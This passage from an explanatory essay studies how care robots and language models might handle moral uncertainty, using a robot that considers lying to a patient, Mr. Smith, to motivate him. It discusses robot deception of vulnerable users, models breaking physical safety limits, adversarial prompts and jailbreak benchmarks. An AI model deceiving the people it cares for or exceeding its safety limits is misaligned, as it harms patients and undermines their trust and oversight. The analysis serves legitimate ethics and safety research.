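For a care robot, it may be best to use the surveys during design and the guards during operation. The surveys could show which features people consider important, such as whether a mistake could hurt someone. The builders could turn these features into guards, discuss them with patients and nurses, and check them. This makes the robot less flexible, because it can't react to a feature that nobody thought of. That seems acceptable for decisions about lying to vulnerable people if the robot is honest by default.

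### Should the robot or the user choose?

A robot that selects its own principle can respond immediately, as it must in a fire, and its user doesn't need to understand weights, thresholds or moral theories. The robot can also decide whether to lie to Mr. Smith without revealing the lie by asking him. But this excludes him from a decision about how others treat him. He may never learn that his robot has switched to utilitarianism, whereas he could inspect, complain about and change a setting.

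The case for user selection is strongest for choices that affect only the user, such as whether the robot may tell Mr. Smith white lies. Where other people are at risk, a publicly agreed selection rule could be fairer than his own choice, but the fairness would come from the agreement rather than from having the robot apply the rule.

User choice and machine choice can overlap. In the energy system by Chaput and colleagues, users mark out the contexts in which the agent should repeat their answer, in effect writing guards that the agent then applies. Dennis and colleagues likewise assume that users are partly responsible for creating the encodings and may do so while the system is running. This division of labour is sensible because a robot may be good at noticing that it is night or that Mr. Smith has been sitting for six hours, but Mr. Smith is better placed to decide what it should do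 in response.

### The designer still chooses

The designer of each of these robots still makes a moral choice, one level above the choice between theories. In Song and Yeung's approach, the builders decide which theories to include and how much calculation counts as easy. With guards, somebody writes the conditions and the values that go with them. With a case store, somebody decides whom to survey, which features to record, and how to measure similarity. Even when a robot adds cases from its own experience, a designer has allowed it to and set up how it does so.

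Dennis and colleagues ask who counts as a stakeholder, and they warn that people could use the same techniques to build a machine that behaves unethically in carefully chosen contexts.

A designer may not foresee what a robot will do, but that doesn't make the robot responsible. Someone who writes a chess program chooses its method but not its moves, and may lose to it. The designer of a care robot may likewise never have considered the junkyard story and might be appalled to hear it. A designer who can't predict what a selection rule will lead to has a reason to test it more thoroughly or restrict it. If Mr. Smith hears the junkyard story because a new sensor made utilitarianism active, somebody chose a rule that let a sensor change the active theory.

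## Can a robot weigh theories instead of selecting one?

A robot can keep a credence in every theory and combine the theories each time it acts, instead of selecting one. Philosophers have worked out several rules for doing this.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord rate the options under each theory by choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. An option is appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same credences in the theories would choose it. An appropriate option may still be wrong according to the true theory.

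Suppose Mr. Smith's robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the principle of double effect. Should it tell him the junkyard story?

### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule, My Favorite Theory, is to act on the theory with the highest credence. Here that is utilitarianism, so the robot lies.

The result of this rule depends on how finely the builders divide the theories. Suppose they split utilitarianism into two versions, one that counts the well-being of fish and one that doesn't, and give each a credence of 0.3. Both versions still favour the lie. But double effect, at 0.4, is now the most credible theory, so the robot tells Mr. Smith the truth, even though the well-being of fish has no bearing on his case.

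Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend the rule by counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a case where they disagree. By that test, the two utilitarianisms are separate theories if Mr. Smith might ever buy an aquarium. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that real people would then have a tiny credence in every theory. In their example, Tracy has a 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Utilitarianism is Tracy's favourite theory, even though all 98 versions of prioritarianism oppose what it recommends.

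The robot can avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, whichever theories permit it. It then lies with or without the fish. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. In another of the book's examples, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and a second is the reverse. A third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice because it avoids any risk of doing something terrible, but neither rule can recommend it because Susan is certain it is wrong.

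### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and his co-authors therefore prefer to multiply each theory's rating of an option by the credence in that theory and add up the results. For option A, the expected choiceworthiness is:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

Here C(T₁) is the credence in theory T₁ and CW₁(A) is how choiceworthy A is according to T₁. The robot picks the option with the highest total. This is the expected utility calculation, with moral theories in place of possible facts.

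In HERA's model, the utilitarian ratings are +4 for lying and −5 for refraining. Double effect supplies only a verdict, so the builder has to turn it into numbers. Let refraining be 0 and lying −k, where k is how wrong the lie is if double effect is correct. Then:

- lying: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × k = 2.4 − 0.4k
- refraining: 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3

The robot lies if k is below 13.5. If the builder sets k at 5, lying scores 0.4 and the robot tells the junkyard story. At 20, lying scores −5.6 and the robot is honest. Neither utilitarianism nor double effect determines the value of k.

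A third option can make k less important. Suppose the robot could joke that the robots of lazy owners end up in the junkyard. The joke might motivate Mr. Smith a little and mislead him a little, so let its utilitarian rating be +2 and its double-effect rating be −0.1k, a tenth of the lie's. Its total is 1.2 − 0.04k, which beats both other options for any k between about 3.3 and 105. The builder then needs to know only that the lie is neither trivial nor extremely serious. These ratings are invented, but they suggest that looking for better options may help more than refining k.

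### Do the theories share a scale?

The missing k is an example of the problem philosophers call intertheoretic comparison. A theory that only ranks options is ordinal, and any numbers in the right order represent it equally well. If double effect is ordinal, k = 1 and k = 1,000 describe the same theory. Utilitarianism also specifies how the differences between options compare, but its unit is arbitrary. A builder could double the utilities in HERA's model to +8 and −10 without changing any utilitarian verdict, but the robot would then lie for any k below 27.

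In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman used software agents to demonstrate the problem. The agents learned by trial and error in a small grid version of the trolley case, with 1 to 10 people on the main track and one on the side track. The utilitarian score fell by one for each person harmed, while the deontological score counted only harm the agent itself caused.

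Ecoffet and Lehman scored the diversion as −1 under one version of deontology and −10 under another. Both versions rank the actions the same way, but the choice between them strongly affected what the agent did. With five people on the track, maximizing expected choiceworthiness favours the diversion if the credence in utilitarianism is above 20% in the first version and above about 71% in the second.

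If comparisons between theories are meaningless, as some philosophers think, the robot's calculation is meaningless too. One reply is that people can make such comparisons, at least in extreme cases. MacAskill and his co-authors imagine Rebecca, who is evenly split between a theory on which pleasure makes a life good and a theory on which self-realization does. She can have a life of maximum pleasure, a life of perfect self-realization, or a life that falls short of the first by only one cocktail and of the second by only one morning of contemplation. The last life seems clearly right for her. That judgement would be hard to explain if we had no idea how losing a cocktail under one theory compares with wasting a life under the other.

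However, the example shows only that a cocktail is worth less than a lifetime's fulfilment. Mr. Smith's builders need to know whether a lie is 13 or 14 times as bad as a unit of utility is good, and people don't seem to have intuitions that precise.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that builders could work out a common scale from experts' answers. For example, suppose care ethicists say that a robot with a credence of 0.7 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in double effect should rate the options in the junkyard story exactly equally. The two theories' weighted values must then be equal, so 0.7 × 9 = 0.3 × k and k is 21. This would at least make the robot consistent across similar lies. But the ethicists' view of the lying case is an input, so the robot's answer in that case can't independently support that view. If ethicists disagreed about when the options should tie, the robot would also need a way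 to combine their answers.

### Fanaticism

Even with a common scale, a theory that almost nobody believes can determine what the robot does if the stakes are high enough under that theory. This is called fanaticism. If k is a million, a credence of 0.001% in double effect is enough to make the robot tell the truth, even though it is 99.999% confident in utilitarianism.

Some absolutists hold that no benefit could justify a lie, which suggests an infinite k. The calculation then rules out the junkyard story if the robot has any credence above zero in their view. If the robot also has some credence in a theory that treats neglecting a patient's health as infinitely wrong, both options score minus infinity and the calculation can't choose between them.

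It is reasonable to care about unlikely disasters. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and a small chance that a lie is a grave wrong might be a good reason not to tell it. But a theory can gain influence by making more extreme claims, without any better argument for them. A builder could also make the robot honest by adding a theory with a tiny credence and an enormous penalty for lying, and someone looking at the credences would still think the robot was utilitarian.

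Computer scientists have proposed replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme scores. Under a median weighted by credence, utilitarianism decides the lying case on its own, because it has more than half the credence. A trimmed mean might drop the highest and lowest 20% of the credence for each option. Double effect would then keep half of its 40%, so the robot would lie for any k below 18, but an infinite k would still make it honest. A theory with a 1% credence would lose all its influence whenever its score was the most extreme. Both methods still require the theories' scores to be on one scale, so the robot still needs a reasonable k, although an unreasonable one would do less damage.

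### Variance normalization

Another response is to give each theory an equal say, adjusted only for its credence. Variance normalization does this by rescaling each theory's ratings so that they have the same spread. For each theory, the robot subtracts the average rating μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

normalized rating of A = (CW(A) − μ) / σ

In the lying case, the utilitarian ratings have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so lying becomes +1 and refraining −1. The ratings under double effect have an average of −k/2 and a standard deviation of k/2, so lying becomes −1 and refraining +1. The weighted totals are:

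- lying: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2
- refraining: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2

So the robot lies for any positive, finite k. Unfortunately, normalization removes the utilitarian stakes along with k. The normalized ratings would be +1 and −1 whether the lie would save Mr. Smith's life or get him to walk an extra ten metres. With two options considered on their own, variance normalization just selects the one that the more credible theory prefers.

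Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging each theory's variance over all the situations the agent encounters. Suppose the robot faces one other decision, whether to cheer Mr. Smith up by telling him that his oversalted soup is delicious. The utilitarian ratings of the two options differ by only 1, while under double effect this lie is as wrong as the junkyard story. The average utilitarian variance is (20.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 10.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.2. The standard deviation for double effect is still k/2.

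| Decision | Utilitarian push towards lying | Double effect's push towards honesty | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkyard story | 0.6 × 9 / 3.2 = 1.69 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.80 | lies |
| Soup | 0.6 × 1 / 3.2 = 0.19 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.80 | tells the truth |

The robot now lies only when a lot of good depends on it, and k still has no effect. In the trolley experiments, the agents using this method also became more willing to throw the switch as the number of people on the track rose.

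A different fault of the method is that adding an option can change the agents' decisions even if none of them chooses it. Ecoffet and Lehman added an option to trigger a "doomsday" event, which scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. No agent chose it, but its presence made the agents do nothing in many cases where they had previously thrown the switch. The −300 widened the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and several became relatively small.

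The same thing could happen to Mr. Smith. Suppose the junkyard decision has a third option, locking away his heart medicine until he exercises. This scores −100 under utilitarianism and is twice as bad as the lie under double effect. If the robot considers only this decision, the utilitarian push towards lying falls to 0.11 and double effect's push towards honesty is 0.49. The robot therefore tells the truth instead of lying, even though it would never choose the third option.

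A builder could delete options that every theory ranks last. Ecoffet and Lehman note that this works for doomsday but that it isn't obvious how to extend it to more complicated cases. Some of the trouble may be unavoidable. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that a deterministic voting system can't satisfy both of the following conditions unless one predetermined theory always decides:

- If every theory prefers A to B, the robot doesn't choose B.
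- Adding an option doesn't make the robot switch between the existing ones.

Variance normalization satisfies the first condition but not the second. For a care robot, that is probably better than failing the first, because it would be hard to defend an action if every theory preferred the same alternative to it.

### Voting and the moral parliament

If theories share no scale, it seems natural to let them vote. The crudest way is to draw a theory at random, with its credence as its chance of being drawn, and follow it. Mr. Smith's robot would then tell the junkyard story about six days in ten. A more serious objection, from Ecoffet and Lehman, is that a robot that draws a new theory for every decision will eventually take a catastrophic action, such as shutting down the internet for good, if a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours it. The chance that the robot will have done so within 1,000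 decisions is 63%.

They tested a more elaborate system, which they call Nash voting. A separate learning program represents each theory and gets the same budget of votes. It can spend them for or against any action, and the agent multiplies each program's votes by the theory's credence. Because the programs learn to vote tactically, the system had two faults:

- **It ignored the stakes.** With one decision to make, each program spent its whole budget on its preferred action, so the more credible theory won however many people were on the track. The agents became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes when they faced two trolleys in a row, because the programs saved votes in case the second decision mattered more.
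- **It didn't compromise.** In a version with three options, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism ranked pushing first, deontology ranked doing nothing first, and the diversion was a reasonable second choice for both. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it.

Variance normalization did choose the diversion when the credences were close. With five people on the track, the scores show why:

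| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

In this example both sets of scores have the same standard deviation, so normalizing them doesn't change the order. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the Nash voters without information about which theory they were up against, the voters sometimes compromised too. This suggests that the problem arose partly because the voters had too much information about their opponents.

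Small details of a voting system can bring back the problem of splitting theories. Suppose each theory's budget equals its credence, and casting v votes uses v² of that budget. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, utilitarianism can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes and deontology √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Splitting deontology into two versions with credences of 0.2 each lets them cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes together and win. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore gave every theory the same budget and applied the credences to the votes afterwards.

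Bostrom's 2009 essay on moral uncertainty describes a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates can negotiate as well as vote, trading support across issues. In Mr. Smith's case, utilitarianism would have six delegates and double effect would have four. If they simply voted on the junkyard story, the robot would lie. But the four might offer to support more frequent reminders and closer health monitoring if the six gave up the lie. Mr. Smith might then end up healthier than if the robot had only lied.

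The majority needs a reason to negotiate, so Bostrom has the delegates behave as if an option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. The six utilitarians then act as though they have a 40% chance of losing, although the option with the most votes always wins.

The parliament's main advantage over maximizing expected choiceworthiness is that it needs no exchange rate between lies and health, because each delegate compares issues only by their own theory's standards. However, a programmer has to decide who makes the first offer, which issues are open to negotiation, and what happens if talks fail, and each of these decisions can change what Mr. Smith hears. Nash voting is roughly a parliament without the negotiations, and its failure to produce a compromise suggests that the negotiations matter.

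A robot's actions also affect its later choices, which most philosophical accounts leave out. The program for double effect might support bringing up the junkyard in conversation on the assumption that the robot will tell the truth about it, but utilitarianism could then win the next vote and the robot would lie. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore had each theory's program predict what the robot would do next with all the theories voting, not what it would do if that theory alone decided.

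### Combining three language models

In 2017 Bogosian argued that designers should respond to moral disagreement by making machines uncertain about morality, and he proposed a procedure that combines several of these methods. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set it out in four steps:

1. Merge the theories that share a scale into one, weighted by credence.
2. For a theory that only ranks options, give each option a score equal to the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. This is a version of the Borda count.
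3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation.
4. Multiply the results by the credences, add them up, and choose the highest total.

Double effect would give the junkyard story −1 and honesty +1 in step 2, so nobody has to invent a k.

Takeshita and colleagues trained a language model on examples for each of three theories and combined the outputs with equal credences. They then tested how often the models agreed with ordinary people's judgements about short descriptions of actions:

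| Model | Agreement with common sense |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| Deontology | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism | 76.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

The combination did best, but this may have little to do with moral uncertainty. Combining several imperfect classifiers usually improves accuracy because their mistakes partly cancel out. If three models with these scores made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. Agreement with common sense is also an odd target for a method meant partly to correct common sense where it is mistaken. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that theory-based models shouldn't match common sense perfectly.

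They also compared the combined model with Delphi, a system trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. Three doctoral students in philosophy assessed 20 pairs of sentences, of which 16 contained enough context to judge. The combined model was right on 14 pairs and Delphi on 13, too small a difference to show that either is better. If the program treated each pair as the full set of options, step 3 would have given an equal vote to every theory that distinguished between the two, making the procedure a simple majority vote among three theories.

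All three students said that neither system would be a useful adviser to an expert in ethics, and two said that neither would help anyone else, because the systems gave no reasons. Takeshita and colleagues had hoped that showing each theory's output would serve as an explanation.

Takeshita and colleagues did not test the method on dilemmas, so their results don't show whether it could handle Mr. Smith's case. For their utilitarian training data, online workers rated the well-being of the person in each sentence, not of everyone affected. A model trained this way might account for the improvement in Mr. Smith's health but not the lie's effect on other patients' trust in their robots.

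### Where do the credences come from?

The robot's credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism was an assumption. In Ecoffet and Lehman's approach, the credences come from the designer or from a survey of the people concerned. Takeshita and colleagues justified equal credences with a survey of philosophers, in which 32% supported consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. *Computer Says I Don't Know* groups people by their moral preferences, and the size of each group could serve as a credence.

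These figures show how popular each theory is, not how likely it is to be true. Philosophers' support for a theory would be some evidence for it if they had studied the arguments carefully and independently, but many of them learned their theories from the same teachers and books. Surveys may be easier to justify if the aim is fairness, because a robot that weights each view in proportion to its supporters treats people more equally than one that follows its designer. But the weights are then voting shares rather than degrees of belief, and a builder who uses one shouldn't claim the benefits of the other.

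A robot could perhaps learn its credences, which Ecoffet and Lehman list as a direction for future research, but it is hard to see what it would learn them from. HERA can update its estimate of what people value when they praise a cake, but no similar observation would show that the principle of double effect is true. For now, Ecoffet and Lehman train their agents under many different credences so that a designer can change the credences later without retraining.

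How much the credences matter depends on k. If the builder used the philosophers' figures for consequentialism and deontology alone, lying would win for any k below about 9.3, not 13.5. MacAskill and his co-authors say that nothing depends on the exact values, and that their approach would work with imprecise credences. A builder could therefore use a range, such as a credence in utilitarianism between 0.5 and 0.7. Lying then wins throughout that range if k is below 9, and honesty wins throughout it if k is above 21. If k is between 9 and 21, the result depends on a more precise credence than anyone has, which would be a good reason for the robot to refer the decision to a nurse.

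### Uncertainty about the method

The builder must also choose a weighing method, and people can disagree about that too. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and a k of 20, the robot lies if it follows the theory with the higher credence or normalizes the two options' ratings, but tells the truth if it maximizes expected choiceworthiness. A robot could assign credences to the methods and average their recommendations. But it would then need a scale for comparing the methods and a reason for averaging them, so the regress that arose for selection rules arises here too.

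MacAskill and his co-authors partly answer this, because they recommend different methods depending on what information the theories provide. If the theories share a unit, the robot should maximize expected choiceworthiness. If each has its own unit, it should normalize their variance first, and if some only rank options, it should use something like the Borda count. So a builder who thinks that double effect only ranks options has a reason not to invent a k, even if having one would give a more convenient result.

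Much of the disagreement then depends on whether utilitarianism and double effect can be measured in the same unit. A builder who is unsure about that is still unsure which method to use. Ecoffet and Lehman expect a range of methods to be acceptable, with the best one depending on the theories and the job.

For a care robot, some of the methods' faults are more serious than others. A robot that ignores the stakes might tell a frightening lie for a trivial benefit, and a robot that can't compromise would never make the joke. Sensitivity to irrelevant options is less worrying if the builders control the list of options and can test what happens when they add one. That favours normalizing over many situations and having the builders check whether the robot's choice changes when they vary the situations, the credences and the options.

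## How do robots run by language models handle several theories?

Every design described so far needs someone to write down principles, utilities or credences. A language model, a program trained to predict text, makes moral judgements without them. Some builders now use such models to plan robots' actions. The model reads an instruction, examines camera images and chooses the next step.

A language model's training text includes the work of utilitarians, Kantians, priests and nurses, so it can produce arguments for or against the junkyard lie. But it has no utilitarian formula that a builder could inspect or delete. HERA's test for double effect gives the same verdict on the same causal model every time, but a language model's verdict on the lie might depend on whether it was told to keep Mr. Smith healthy or to treat him with respect, although neither instruction names a theory.

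A language model can contain many ethical outlooks and still favor some over others. In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 four dilemmas without telling it which values to follow, and presented the answer options in six different orders. In three of the dilemmas, it gave the same answer all six times. A robot without instructions may therefore have a fairly stable ranking of values that nobody chose or wrote down.

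### Writing the policy into the prompt

Rao and colleagues think developers should build as few moral values as possible into a language model, because people in different cultures and jobs will use it. Whoever deploys the model should instead put an ethical policy in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A policy says which principles matter more than others, at one of three levels of detail. For Mr. Smith's robot, the levels might look like this:

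- Level 2 names only the principles: "honesty over beneficence".
- Level 1 adds what they apply to: "honesty towards patients over improving their health".
- Level 0 refers to the case itself: "telling Mr. Smith the truth about the junkyard over getting him to exercise".

A Level 0 policy practically contains the answer, so the model needs reading comprehension more than ethical reasoning to follow it. A Level 2 policy may be too vague to settle a case, and then the model should reply that it can't decide.

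To test this, Rao and colleagues wrote 18 policies for each dilemma, covering virtue ethics, consequentialism and deontology at all three levels, with each policy also reversed. GPT-4 gave the answer they considered correct 93% of the time. It scored 100% with deontological policies, 94% with consequentialist ones and 85% with those based on virtues. The older GPT-3 scored 53%, little better than chance, because it mostly repeated its original answer whatever the policy.

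The 93% score partly measures agreement with the researchers' own reading of the policies, since the best of five human annotators who answered the same questions matched the "correct" answer in only 51 of 72 cases. Also, because "can't decide" was never the correct answer, the experiment couldn't show whether GPT-4 would give that answer when a policy was too vague, which a care company would want to know.

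All the models tended to stick to their own view in only one dilemma, which was about deception. Rajesh can get a home near his work if he deceives his neighbours, whose cultural beliefs conflict with his eating meat. Under a policy that put compassion for their beliefs above justice, GPT-4 still told him to take the home, arguing that he could eat meat and respect his neighbours at the same time. Mr. Smith's robot could make a similar mistake by telling the junkyard story under an "honesty first" policy and explaining that it respects him.

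These models are long out of date, and newer tests for robots mostly check obedience to safety rules, not to ethical theories. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which includes limits for particular robot bodies, such as how much force an arm may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing deployed robots, every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke such limits at least 30% of the time when it had to combine them with physics and images. Newer models have since replaced both. Because the tested models broke limits much clearer than "follow the principle of double effect", good results on written dilemmas are weak evidence that a robot would follow an ethical theory in someone's home.

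The ASIMOV-2.0 team also trained models to reason explicitly about the limits in their instructions. The project page, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, reports that these models satisfied the limits better than any others. Similar training might help with ethical policies, though builders would first need examples of what each policy requires.

### Steerable and Overton pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguish several ways a model can accommodate more than one moral view. A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt whichever view it is told to. It has Overton pluralism if its answer presents the whole range of reasonable views.

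Putting an ethical policy in the prompt depends on steerable pluralism, the model's ability to adopt a particular view when instructed to. This is user selection if Mr. Smith writes the policy, but if the care company writes it, the company has chosen for him. If the model decides which view to adopt in each situation, this is autonomous selection, and nobody can read the rule it uses to choose.

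Overton pluralism leaves the choice to a person. A nurse who asks whether to allow white lies could get the utilitarian, Kantian and care-based arguments and decide for herself. This is useful when someone sets up the robot or when the robot refers a decision to a human, but it can't settle what the robot does next.

How far users can steer a model also depends on its developer. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic sets the outer limits, companies that build products on Claude can adjust its default behaviour within them, and users can make further adjustments within what those companies allow. The constitution instructs Claude to basically never tell lies, including white lies. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also rank instructions by who gives them, but they treat honesty towards the user as a default that explicit instructions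 can change.

Mr. Smith might therefore be able to permit white lies from a robot that runs one company's model but not from a robot that runs the other's. Neither document lists ethical theories for users to choose from. A user can ask for a Kantian analysis of a problem, but that doesn't make the model follow Kant in its other decisions. Both companies wrote mainly about software assistants, so a care company would have to work out how the rules apply to a robot that hands out pills.

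### A distribution over fifteen theories

Researchers can try to measure which theories are relevant to a case instead of telling a model which one to use. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads about a dilemma and estimates which of 15 theories best fits the decision and the reasoning behind it. The theories include five kinds each of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, such as act utilitarianism and the ethics of care.

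The system works in three steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, scores how far the case fits each of the three families. The scores add up to 1, so the junkyard story might get 0.6 for consequentialism, 0.3 for deontology and 0.1 for virtue ethics.
2. Other models convert the text into 1,920 numbers that represent its meaning. The system adds facts about the context, such as how severe the consequences are and how long they last.
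3. A set of classifiers combines all this and assigns a probability to each of the 15 theories.

Aijaz and colleagues collected 450 cases, 30 for each theory, and measured how often the system's first choice was right:

| Information used | Correct theory |
|---|---|
| Text, context and family scores | 88.9% |
| Text and context | 85.6% |
| Text and family scores | 81.1% |
| Text only | 77.8% |

Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the system clearly learned something, but the family scores added little. All four percentages fit a test set of 90 cases. If the set was that size, the scores helped with three cases. Even this could be an overestimate. Online forums didn't supply enough cases for some theories, so Aijaz and colleagues had DeepSeek write more. A language model may more easily identify the theory in a story that a similar model wrote to illustrate it.

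The probabilities were originally quite spread out, as one would expect if moral reasoning draws on several theories at once. Aijaz and colleagues then sharpened them, which reduced their entropy (a measure of spread) from 1.66 to 0.61. Sharpening keeps the same theory first but makes the others look less relevant, which seems a strange choice for a system meant to represent pluralism.

A score of 0.6 for consequentialism measures how closely a text resembles consequentialist reasoning. It isn't a credence, or how likely consequentialism is to be true, so a builder can't use it to calculate expected choiceworthiness. The score would also make a poor selection rule, because the wording of a nurse's notes could change which theory the robot follows, much as a new sensor could under Song and Yeung's rule.

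Aijaz and colleagues don't propose using the system this way, and they say it doesn't resolve conflicts between theories. They suggest that an uncertain classification could be a reason to involve a human. This is sensible, but it would miss some hard cases. For example, the system could be very confident that the reasoning behind the junkyard story is utilitarian, even though people disagree about whether the lie is right.

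### Deliberating above a minimum

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects to choosing only one theory for each decision. He argues that machines with several theories usually apply only one to each case, so they are pluralist in name only. This fairly describes Song and Yeung's design when a single rule is active, but it is less fair to MedEthEx, which he also lists, because MedEthEx evaluates autonomy, harm and benefit together in every case.

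He proposes instead a language model that deliberates by listing who is affected and what is at stake, producing arguments from several moral perspectives, discarding unacceptable arguments, and weighing the rest. His example is Mr. Johnson, a care-home resident with severe cognitive impairment who is fighting off essential treatment and endangering people nearby. The robot would combine the perspectives by giving him a minimal sedative, guiding him gently and reassuring him.

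This sounds like what a good nurse would do, but it doesn't show that the robot needs several theories, because a consequentialist who counted Mr. Johnson's fear and loss of dignity as harms could recommend the same thing. The better argument for deliberation is that it can produce new options. HERA's model of the lying case has only two options, whereas a language model could easily suggest that the robot ask Mr. Smith why he doesn't want to exercise.

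The deliberation has a universal layer and a local one. The universal layer sets a moral threshold that rules out certain arguments and outcomes everywhere, such as killing one person to give their organs to five others. The model would learn this threshold from philosophical literature and from cases where a respectable theory leads to a terrible result. Within those limits, the local layer would learn how a particular community weighs its values. One care home could give more weight to honesty and another to health, much as users can choose from a limited menu of options that meet a moral minimum.

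The threshold is less neutral than the word "universal" suggests. Yaacov would use it to rule out refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though he grants that deontology may support the refusal. Many people would agree with him, but the machine would be ruling out an absolutist's theory before deliberation began. It is also unclear which side of the threshold the junkyard story falls on.

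Full deliberation would be too slow for many situations, so Yaacov adds a faster model trained to imitate its results. He also assumes that the system has already detected that a situation is morally significant, and acknowledges that this is a gap. The gap matters for Mr. Smith because a planner might produce the junkyard story as an ordinary motivational technique, like praise or a reminder, without triggering deliberation.

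Yaacov's framework has not been built yet. He calls it a conceptual blueprint and reports no experiments, so his claims about what deliberation would achieve are predictions. He wrote the example of Mr. Johnson himself as an illustration.

### Constitutions for robots

Google DeepMind has tested the simpler idea of giving robots rules in ordinary language. In 2009 roboticists explained that they couldn't program Asimov's laws because the laws were in English, but a language model can take rules in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) defines a constitution as a set of rules in ordinary language that someone places at the start of a model's prompt.

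They generated most of their constitutions automatically. A model added something dangerous, such as a chainsaw, to a photo from a robot's camera, described what could go wrong and wrote a rule against it. Another step merged thousands of rules into a shorter list. The model then looked for situations in which a rule would lead to a bad result and amended the rule. For example, Asimov's first law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law lets the robot minimize harm. Townsend and colleagues' groups add "unless" clauses in much the same way, but people find the exceptions instead of a model.

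The constitutions don't name ethical theories, but their rules can conflict just as theories do. One constitution puts human safety and well-being above all other goals and also bars the robot from being manipulative. The safety rule could support the junkyard story, but the rule against manipulation forbids it. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that these conflicts remain and leave them to future work.

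To compare constitutions, they created the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains questions about images, injuries reported by hospitals, and moral dilemmas. The model had to judge whether an instruction violated its constitution, and its score was how often this matched people's view of whether the instruction was undesirable. In "adversary" mode, the prompt also told the model to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution. Some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro were:

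| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| "You Decide" | 63 | 76.1% | 29.9% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from robot images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

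Sermanet and colleagues' headline figure of 84.3% is the longest constitution's average score across the two modes. In normal mode, that constitution scores only about four points higher than no constitution, and slightly lower than a two-line appeal to what a good person would do. The comparison with no constitution is not quite fair, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable. The long constitution is mainly useful when the model's own values are bad or someone has tampered with them.

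A long constitution is also hard for people to control. Sermanet and colleagues want humans to review and edit the text, and they decline to recommend one constitution for everyone, since a hospital and a factory need different rules. At 297,982 characters, though, the text is about 50,000 words long. Mr. Smith could read Asimov's three laws or a page about white lies, but he is unlikely to find the one amendment in a text that long that lets the robot deceive him.

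Rules in English also need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard this as a moral judgement on which people differ, not a plain error.

DeepMind has since extended the benchmark from judging instructions to handling them. ASIMOV-Agentic, released in July 2026, measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Mr. Smith's robot would need this last skill to consult a nurse.

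ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November 2026 and tests whether disguised requests can trick a robot into doing something dangerous. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Both pairs of figures come from Google, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified the results. The improvement is probably real, but a request for the junkyard story might not count as dangerous.

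### Does the stated theory decide what the robot does?

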